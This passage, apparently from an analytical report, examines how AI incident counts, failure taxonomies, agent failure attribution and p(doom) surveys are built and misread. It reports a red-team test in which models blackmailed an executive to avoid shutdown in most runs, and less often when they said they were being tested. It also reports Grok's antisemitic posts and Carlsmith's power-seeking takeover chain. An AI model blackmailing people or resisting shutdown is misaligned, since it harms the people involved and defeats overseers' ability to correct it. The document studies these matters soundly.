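AIID's guide avoids this choice between the user and the AI. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its human operators and the permissions they give it. Under their rules, a bad permission setting wouldn't disqualify the Amazon outage as an AI incident, though editors would still have to decide whether the outage did enough harm.

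### Blaming the AI

People also blame AI for things that other people set up or allowed. In August 2026, the OECD monitor listed a leak of more than nine million facial images from ClarityCheck, a company that uses AI to search for people by photo. The images leaked because someone had misconfigured the company's storage, a mistake that could expose customer data at a company that doesn't use AI. AIID's guide excludes leaks caused by failures of ordinary access controls, even if the data belonged to an AI program, so its editors would probably have left this one out.

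Other cases are harder to sort. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and produced antisemitic posts. Stanford HAI notes that its developer, xAI, had relaxed its safety filters shortly before. The company called the episode a failure of content controls, while critics argued that its decision to weaken them had made the harm predictable. AI was certainly a but-for cause, since the chatbot wrote the posts, but calling this an "AI failure" leaves out the developer's decision to relax the filters.

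One AIID entry from 2025 concerns an unmanned US Navy vessel that reportedly capsized a support boat after receiving an inadvertent command. If a person sent the command by mistake, an investigator using NHTSA's method might well have recorded an operator error. The same event could then raise both the share of accidents due to human error and the number of AI incidents, which is a problem only if someone treats human error and AI incidents as mutually exclusive.

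### What the EU's definition would count

The European Union's AI Act could produce a count that depends less on the press, because it requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

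The word "indirectly" would cover cases that an immediate-cause rule leaves out. Suppose an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it and the patient dies. The death could be classed as the doctor's error under a last-failure rule but still be a serious AI incident under the Act, even if the doctor should have caught the mistake. A death like Herzberg's could also count, whatever the safety driver was doing.

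Other parts of the Act would make the count smaller. The main reporting duty covers only "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in medical devices or in hiring, so most of the scams and fake videos in AIID would be excluded. The November outages would also be excluded, even if they had happened in Europe, because services that come back within hours haven't been irreversibly disrupted.

A count under the Act would also depend on companies' judgment. A company has to report once it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Companies have a reason to attribute an incident to user error when others would call it an AI failure, as Amazon's reply shows. If regulators penalized late reports heavily, companies might instead report every doubtful case, and the count would rise without any change in harm.

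The reporting duty for high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, in some cases until August 2028. Even on the original schedule, there would not yet be a full year of reports on them to compare with the press-based counts. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

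## What do percentages from lists of AI failure types show?

Percentages from lists of AI failure types show how common each category is in one collection, under one set of sorting rules. A failure taxonomy is a fixed list of categories into which researchers sort failures or risks. Incident databases cover reported events, but some taxonomies cover risks that may never occur, and others cover errors that did no harm. The percentages can change a great deal if researchers count something else or make a different choice about where to put cases that fit more than one category.

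### Risks named in documents

The AI Risk Repository, kept by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is a collection built from other people's lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe how they copied risks out of published documents and sorted each one by its source, by whether it was intentional, and by whether it arises before or after people start using the system. The current version covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents:

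| Question | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the risk? | AI 42% | Human 38% | Other 20% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35% | No 35% | Other 30% |
| When does it arise? | Before use 13% | After use begins 62% | Other 25% |

Each entry in the repository is a risk named in some document, and it may never have hurt anyone. The 42 percent is therefore not the share of AI harm that machines cause by themselves. The repository also doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are, so a chatbot that swears and a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon each count once.

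The same risk is also counted again each time another document names it. In the March 2025 version, roughly 97 of the 1,612 entries were about unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, and those 97 came from about 41 documents. The total grows as the researchers find more lists. MIT Sloan reported 777 risks from 43 documents for the first release, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more documents in December 2025. AI's share rose from 41 to 42 percent between the March 2025 version and the current one because of what the new documents contained, not because AI changed.

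In the spreadsheet, 42 percent of risks are listed as caused by AI and 38 percent as caused by humans. Counting documents instead of risks gives much higher percentages. Of the 74 documents, 70 (95 percent) name at least one risk caused by AI, and 65 (88 percent) name at least one caused by humans.

The repository's coders put risks with both a human and an AI cause under "Other", along with the ambiguous ones. In the US crash survey, most mixed cases were attributed to the driver. If every "Other" entry had both causes and were counted under both headings, the AI share would rise to 62 percent and the human share to 58 percent. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI interacting.

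A risk's category can also depend on how a document describes the risk, because the coders followed the original wording. For example, a hiring program that rejects women would probably go under "human" if the document attributed the problem to developers choosing poor training data, and under "AI" if it said only that the program discriminates. One person coded each risk, and the team hasn't tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories.

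Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could address the risks attributed to humans through training requirements and those attributed to AI through technical standards. The percentages don't support that division, because a technical standard could stop a person from misusing a model, and better-trained developers could catch a model that discriminates.

### Errors in teams of AI agents

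*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that actually occurred in multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work on a task together. Each agent is a language model with its own role. In one of these systems, ChatDev, agents play the chief executive, programmer and tester of a software company.

The researchers read the logs of 150 runs, or attempts at a task, and drew up a list of 14 failure types in three categories. They then used a language model to apply the list on a larger scale. By October 2025, when they revised the paper, they had 1,642 labeled runs from seven systems. The shares had changed since the first versions, which covered about 200 runs:

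| Category | Examples | Early 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's advice, drifting off the task | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, failing to catch errors | 21.3% | 23.5% |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gave the older figures in June 2026.

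These are shares of labels, not of runs. A run can have several labels, so the 44.2 percent doesn't mean that bad design ruined 44.2 percent of the runs. Cemri and colleagues also published counts for 400 runs with two freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, and these show how misleading shares of labels can be. The percentages below come from adding up those counts:

| System and model | Labels | Design | Misalignment | Verification |
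|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev with Qwen | 293 | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| MetaGPT with Qwen | 213 | 24% | 15% | 61% |
| ChatDev with CodeLlama | 801 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| MetaGPT with CodeLlama | 580 | 52% | 24% | 24% |

In MetaGPT, another imitation software company, verification's share of failure labels fell from 61 percent with Qwen to 24 percent with CodeLlama. The number of verification labels rose slightly, from 130 to 137, but their share fell because CodeLlama made far more errors of other kinds. Someone who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that CodeLlama was better at checking its work.

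The systems in the first two rows use the same model, yet design accounts for 78 percent of the labels in one and 24 percent in the other. The overall figure of 44.2 percent therefore depends heavily on which systems the researchers included.

The percentages also depend on the list. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, drew up their own list from 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. The most common problems were failures to recover from mistakes and to reach sound group decisions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that three of the 14 types, including repeated steps, don't arise among agents that keep private information from one another.

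Errors also occur in successful runs, much as drivers are often distracted on trips without a crash. Cemri and colleagues found that MetaGPT's agents disobeyed the task's requirements in 33 percent of successful runs and 17 percent of failed ones. The percentages suggest only 12 successful runs and 18 failed ones, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, the errors in successful runs are a good reason not to assume that every labeled error caused a failure.

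*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a clearer difference. With one model, Gemini 3 Flash, agents verified something incorrectly in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. Part of that gap probably exists because a system that accepts its own wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to verify it. The paper also lists how common the failure types were in "our trajectories", but the shares for at least six types exactly match those of Cemri and colleagues, so the list probably describes the 2025 runs rather than new ones.

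### When 95 percent agreement isn't impressive

All these shares depend on coders applying the categories consistently. But if one category is very common, two coders will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders sort 1,000 crashes, and each puts 940 under "human" and 60 under "other". If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, both would choose "human" for about 884 crashes (94 percent of 940) and "other" for about 4. Chance agreement is therefore 88.7 percent. If the coders agree on 950 crashes, or 95 percent, kappa is (0.95 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or only 0.56.

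The reason is that nearly all the agreement is on "human". If the two categories had been equally common, 95 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90. The coders disagree on 50 crashes, 25 in each direction. The first coder labels 60 crashes "other", and the second agrees on only 35 of them, or 58 percent. That disagreement would matter a great deal to someone using the data to find dangerous roads.

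Cemri and colleagues' language model shows the same effect. It matched human experts on 94 percent of labels, but its kappa was 0.77. Together, these figures imply that the model and the experts would agree about 74 percent of the time by chance, as would happen if both marked any given failure type as present about 15 percent of the time. Without worked examples in its instructions, the model's raw agreement fell only to 89 percent, but its kappa fell to 0.58.

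The human experts had a kappa of 0.88 with one another, but that figure comes from only 15 runs, and they had refined the definitions together. Coders may agree less when they have to pick a single main category. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators used four categories derived from the same taxonomy. Their kappa for the main category was 0.62, calculated with a version of the measure for more than two coders.

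A high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right. If they followed a rule to blame the driver whenever a driver could have braked, they might agree almost perfectly and still miss most of the dangerous roads.

### The earliest error or the last

Some researchers try to find the step where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human experts named the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error.

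An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, which is a version of the but-for test. When several errors qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. The crash survey's researchers usually chose the last failure. In the county with 100 crashes, the clerk's last-event rule attributed 90 crashes to drivers and 10 to roads. The earliest-error rule would attribute 30 of the same 100 crashes to drivers and 70 to roads, because the slick road came first in the 60 mixed crashes.

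Under this definition, correcting even a harmless early slip would count as saving the run, because the definition assumes that all later steps then go right. The annotators therefore had to judge which mistakes were serious, and Zhang and colleagues admit that this could be "subjective at times". The work took three people 84 hours in total, and each was initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

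*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the target differently, as the step at which failure becomes unrecoverable, and uses 1,750 runs from a larger successor called Who&When Pro. That step is closer to the crash survey's "critical event" and can come much later than the initial mistake. An agent that misreads a question at step 2 may still be able to reread it until it submits an answer at step 9.

In 2025, the best automated methods named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. These are averages over several settings, and random guessing would have scored about 21 and 12 percent. Results have improved a lot since then, as Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, report. The table shows the best scores for methods that weren't told the correct answer to the task:

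| Part of the benchmark | What the method had to name | Random guess | Best in the 2025 paper | Best by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems generated by an algorithm | Agent | 29.1% | 51.1% | 71.2% |
| | Step | 19.1% | 16.6% | 55.2% |
| System designed by hand | Agent | 12.0% | 53.4% | 72.4% |
| | Step | 4.2% | 8.8% | 29.3% |

The last row has the longest logs, some with more than 100 steps. It is also based on only 58 failures, so 29.3 percent means 17 correct answers.

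A "wrong" answer may sometimes be defensible, because people disagree about these labels too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had three annotators mark every step they thought contributed to a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one annotator, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators had to name one agent and one step. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement on a scale similar to kappa was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

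A failure may not be any agent's fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to rule out a broken test or a missing permission first, and to record a failure as "unresolved" when the evidence doesn't show which possible cause was responsible. Who&When always names an agent, just as the crash survey nearly always named a driver, a vehicle or a road.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed 596 failed runs to find the first action that made success impossible, and found one in only 66, or 11 percent. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. For these runs, they labeled the point where it gave up, which is usually at or near the end.

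As a result, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on their data. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance. Similarly, a program that answered "driver" for every crash would match the US survey about 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of zero. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats such a rule. Several published methods clearly beat it on other benchmarks, so some of the recent progress is real.

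### What the categories are good for

Taxonomies can still be useful to people who build or regulate AI. A shared list of failure types makes cases easier to compare, especially when researchers hold the tasks constant. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with the same model on the same programming problems. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer design and misalignment errors than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification errors. Because these figures compare error counts on the same tasks, they avoid the problem with percentage shares, and they give MetaGPT's developers a good reason to work on testing.

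Rough attributions can also identify the right component even when they are unreliable for single cases. In the hand-designed system in Who&When, the experts attributed failures most often to the web-browsing agent. All three of Zhang and colleagues' automated methods did the same, although they usually identified the wrong step. A developer could reasonably start by examining that agent.

The MIT repository can reveal neglected subjects. Only 7 percent of its documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 percent mention the welfare of AI systems. Those figures don't measure how serious the risks are, but they help someone check a safety plan for gaps.

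*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) uses the 14 types sensibly. It gives each failed run every label that applies, plus one main label, and states that the labels describe the remaining failures without identifying their causes.

To find out whether fixing a type of error prevents failures, someone has to fix it and run the system again. Cemri and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's product chief sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too early, so they rewrote the agents' instructions to let only the senior agent end a conversation, among other changes. ChatDev then completed 11 of 32 programming tasks, up from 8. In a separate test, they made the agents keep revising until the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviews had been addressed, and ChatDev completed 13. With so few tasks, the exact gains are uncertain. In a team of agents that solved math problems, more specialized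 roles raised accuracy from about 84 to 89 percent with GPT-4o but made no clear difference with GPT-4.

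## Can a headline probability of AI catastrophe be read like a crash statistic?

A headline probability of AI catastrophe cannot be read like a crash statistic. It is a single quoted chance of a large future harm, such as human extinction from AI, and it summarizes what people believe about something that has never happened. The 94 percent figure summarized thousands of crashes that researchers had investigated. If NHTSA's researchers had miscounted, someone could go back to the case files and correct the total. Nobody can check a 10 percent chance of extinction that way, and the number would not be proven wrong whether humanity survived or went extinct.

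The margin of error also means something different. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave their chances of extinction or something similar, and the average was 16.2 percent, plus or minus about 1.2 points. That margin is narrower than the 2.2 points on the crash survey's 94 percent, but it measures uncertainty about the average opinion of AI researchers. Surveying ten times as many researchers would shrink the margin without providing more information about AI.

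Both kinds of figure depend on a definition, a sample and sometimes a condition. People who quote the figures tend to leave these out, as officials did when they replaced "critical reason" with "cause".

### Five numbers from 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post and a colleague's supporting reply introduced the public to "p(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios lists several estimates of it, and Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives others.

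| Person | Chance | Of what | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not given | None given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not given | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | Not given | None given |
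| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

These percentages are not a reliable way to rank people by how worried they are. Amodei's 25 percent may include disasters that most people survive. Williams's 70 percent applies only if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. Someone who agreed with him might also put the chance of regulation or a slowdown at 80 percent, and the risk in that case at 5 percent. Their overall estimate would be 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 5, or 18 percent, which is within Hinton's range.

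### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known claim of this kind is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* collects versions from 2023. Tristan Harris, a critic of technology companies, made the claim the main argument of a popular talk, and the physicist Max Tegmark repeated it in Time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that "over 700 top academics" had answered the question.

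The source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied. One question asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, meaning that half of those who answered gave 10 percent or more.

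Only 162 people answered that question, so Harari's number was wrong. Harris's version kept the loss of control but dropped the disempowerment, and Tegmark's dropped both. All of them presented half of the respondents as half of a profession. AI Impacts had also told respondents in the questionnaire that many questions involved "substantial uncertainties" and asked only for their "current best guesses".

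Sundin's correction also contains a mistake. He divided 162 by 4,271 and reported a 4 percent response rate. But AI Impacts had shown the question to only a random fraction of respondents, to keep the survey short, so most people never saw it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that in 2023 an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. The smaller group does make the result less precise, and with 162 answers, the "half" has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

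Sundin also overlooked a survey question that supports the claim. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Of the 559 people who answered, 48 percent gave at least 10 percent to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and a quarter gave it zero.

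Sundin was right that quoting only the bad outcomes gives a one-sided picture. On average, the same people gave an "extremely good" outcome a 24 percent chance and an extremely bad one a 14 percent chance. He joked that the headline could have been that AI has a 50 percent chance of leading to paradise, since a fifth of them put the chance of the best outcome at 50 percent or more.

### The larger survey of 2023

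In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. Each respondent saw the broad question about outcomes and one of three narrower questions about extinction or similar disempowerment.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
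|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10 percent ranged from 38 percent on the first question to 51 percent on the last. The claim that half of respondents did so was therefore still true in a sample four times as large, but only for the wording that produced the highest answers. A fairer summary would be "between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question".

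The answers are also logically inconsistent. People rated the last row as more likely than the second, which is impossible because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, since different people had answered the two questions. That is now unlikely, because the gap between the two means in 2023 would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. AI Impacts also suggested that people judge a specific, vivid story to be more likely than a vague one, which fits the results better.

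The medians exaggerate this gap. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a modest share give slightly higher answers. The median in the last row is twice the median in the second row, but the mean is only a fifth higher.

Small slips in wording also matter when answers are round numbers. Grace and colleagues counted people who answered "10% or higher", but in one sentence of their paper they describe this group as estimating "a greater than 10% chance", which excludes anyone who answered exactly 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) repeats the stronger wording, reporting that roughly 40 percent of respondents indicated a chance above 10 percent.

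Grace considers the word "extinction" a more serious problem. Her team added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover futures that would effectively end humanity while leaving some people alive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to everyone dying. She thinks it may be a small part, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. The survey answers therefore don't support a headline about AI killing everyone.

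### Who answered, and what examples they saw

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he objected to its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many unconcerned researchers also declined, the survey's risk estimates would be too high.

Grace's evidence suggests that concern about AI didn't strongly affect who replied. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team offered $50 to attract people who had no interest in the subject. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5 percent. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and tended to give higher numbers, which lowered the overall results. This doesn't rule out bias from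 the 85 percent who didn't reply, but it makes it hard to attribute the 5 percent to a worried minority.

The examples people see can matter far more. Grace and colleagues describe a related study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the others'.

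Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people with more practice using numbers may be less prone to it. She also points out that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole percentage would type 0 or 1, not 5. That is a good reason to think AI researchers meant roughly what they wrote. But answers that can change a millionfold don't reflect a settled belief, at least among the general public.

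### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Later surveys haven't produced a better single number, partly because they asked about different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looked for reasons why estimates range from effectively zero (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. That makes a survey of AI researchers less authoritative, but it doesn't show whether their estimates would rise or fall if they knew more. In Grace's 2023 data, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

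*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 types of risk. They judged that 18 had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Assuming practical safeguards, they put the number at five.

These results sound more alarming than the 2023 survey's, but "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Someone could expect AI to cause losses on that scale within five years and still think extinction almost impossible.

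The 18 risks can't be added together either. If each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10 percent if they always occurred together. The actual chance depends on how much the risks overlap, as with the causes of crashes.

Changing the sample can affect the figure as much as changing the definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject an adapted version of the 2023 question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the researchers' 5 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the adapted question also added a qualification about "unimpeded" AI development, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between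 the surveys.

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported how language models answered the 2023 question when given it word for word. The models' 10 percent isn't an independent estimate, because their huge training datasets very likely include the survey results and many articles quoting them.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes another new survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Concern has probably grown, but the two questions differ, and neither answer can be converted into a probability. A researcher might want to stop development because of a 2 percent risk of extinction,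 or because of job losses.

### A tournament for forecasters

One response to these problems is to pay skilled forecasters to think carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament the institute ran with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. Participants exchanged arguments for months and could earn money by persuading one another.

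Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the results for human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters', and the experts disagreed widely among themselves. Few people changed their minds. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

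Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Those questions cover subjects including renewable energy, bioweapons and AI test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that if we trust either group's estimates of AI risk, it should be the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually beat subject experts. These results don't support that preference.

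Even a clear winner might not have shown whose estimates of rare events were better. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet a standard scoring method would need on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better, because the two differ only on very rare events.

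That total is so large partly because the imaginary forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, about 1,000 of them on events with a true probability below 1 percent. But no tournament comes close to that either, so a good record on everyday questions is little help in judging whether someone's estimate of the probability of extinction should be 0.4 percent or 0.004 percent.

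### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each one and multiply. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the result is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Six steps at 60 percent each give 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent, while six steps at 80 percent give 26 percent. Two people could find each other's estimate for every step reasonable and still reach final probabilities that differ more than fivefold.

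The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the probability that AI systems would escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
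| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. An estimate can double like this without a major change of mind. Raising the 40s to 46, the 65s to 75 and the 80 to 92 would give 10 percent, and few people could justify choosing 40 over 46.

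The multiplication is valid only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone finds it equally plausible that the six steps are all 60 percent likely or all 90 percent likely. Using the average, 75 percent, for every step gives 18 percent. But the two possibilities give 4.7 and 53 percent, which average 29 percent. Multiplying averages gives too low an answer here because it treats the steps as unrelated, even though if one is 90 percent likely, the others are too.

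The way someone divides up the scenario also biases the estimate. A list of things that must all go wrong tends to produce a small risk. If someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 60 percent chance, the risk is 95 percent. Carlsmith's chain also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out, for example, people who deliberately use AI to make a biological weapon.

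A chain of estimates lets people disagree about a specific step, which they can't do with only a p(doom) of 5 percent. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median respondent gave only one of them, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. That bears on Carlsmith's fourth step, though his estimate assumes the first three steps and theirs doesn't.

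### The 96 percent blackmail rate

Some alarming percentages do come from counting events, but the events are test runs. *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, reported that the company's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs. In the test, the model managed email for a fictional company and read messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

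The denominator was 100 runs of that one scenario. The researchers had built it so that the model had few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they said they had seen no evidence of such behavior in real use. The 96 percent isn't the chance that an AI assistant will blackmail its user. Estimating that would also require knowing the exposure, or how often assistants encounter such a situation. If it came up once in ten million email tasks, and models behaved as they did in the test, there would be about one case of blackmail per ten million tasks.

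The test was still worth running. Nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail just as often, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's training. Companies were also beginning to give AI systems access to email with little supervision. Car makers crash cars into walls for a similar reason. If the dummy hits the steering wheel in every test, the car has a fault worth fixing, even though very few car trips end in that kind of crash.

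The rate also depended on details of the test. In a slightly different version that Anthropic had published a month earlier, the same model chose blackmail in 84 percent of runs. In another experiment, the researchers prompted the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was in a test. The comparison doesn't prove that the model's statements caused the difference, but it suggests that artificial tests could understate, not only overstate, what a model would do in a situation it treats as real.

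### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to combine past cases with theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know from physics how frequency falls with size, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

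They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both points are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That argument is about who should have to justify restrictions, so it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

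Grace replies that policy always rests on guesses about the future. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes down a number. She doesn't consider the survey forecasts highly reliable, but she thinks they are a reason for urgent, more careful study and that they disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

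A government that refuses to estimate the chance of a catastrophe can still imply an estimate through its decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 trillion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe whose damage the government puts at $1,000 trillion, several years of the world's economic output. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.2 percent. If the government accepts the other figures but rejects the precaution as too expensive, it is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

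In this case the disagreement in the tournament wouldn't matter, because the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the experts' 3 percent are both above the 0.2 percent threshold. If the precaution cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be 2 percent, and the two groups' estimates would lead to opposite decisions. A rough estimate can therefore be good enough for deciding on a cheap precaution but not on an expensive one.

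The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that the probability hardly matters if the value placed on preventing a catastrophe is high enough. If the government counted all the people who might ever be born and valued preventing the catastrophe a hundred times as highly, even the $10 trillion precaution would be worth buying at a probability of 0.02 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is enough reason to believe in God.

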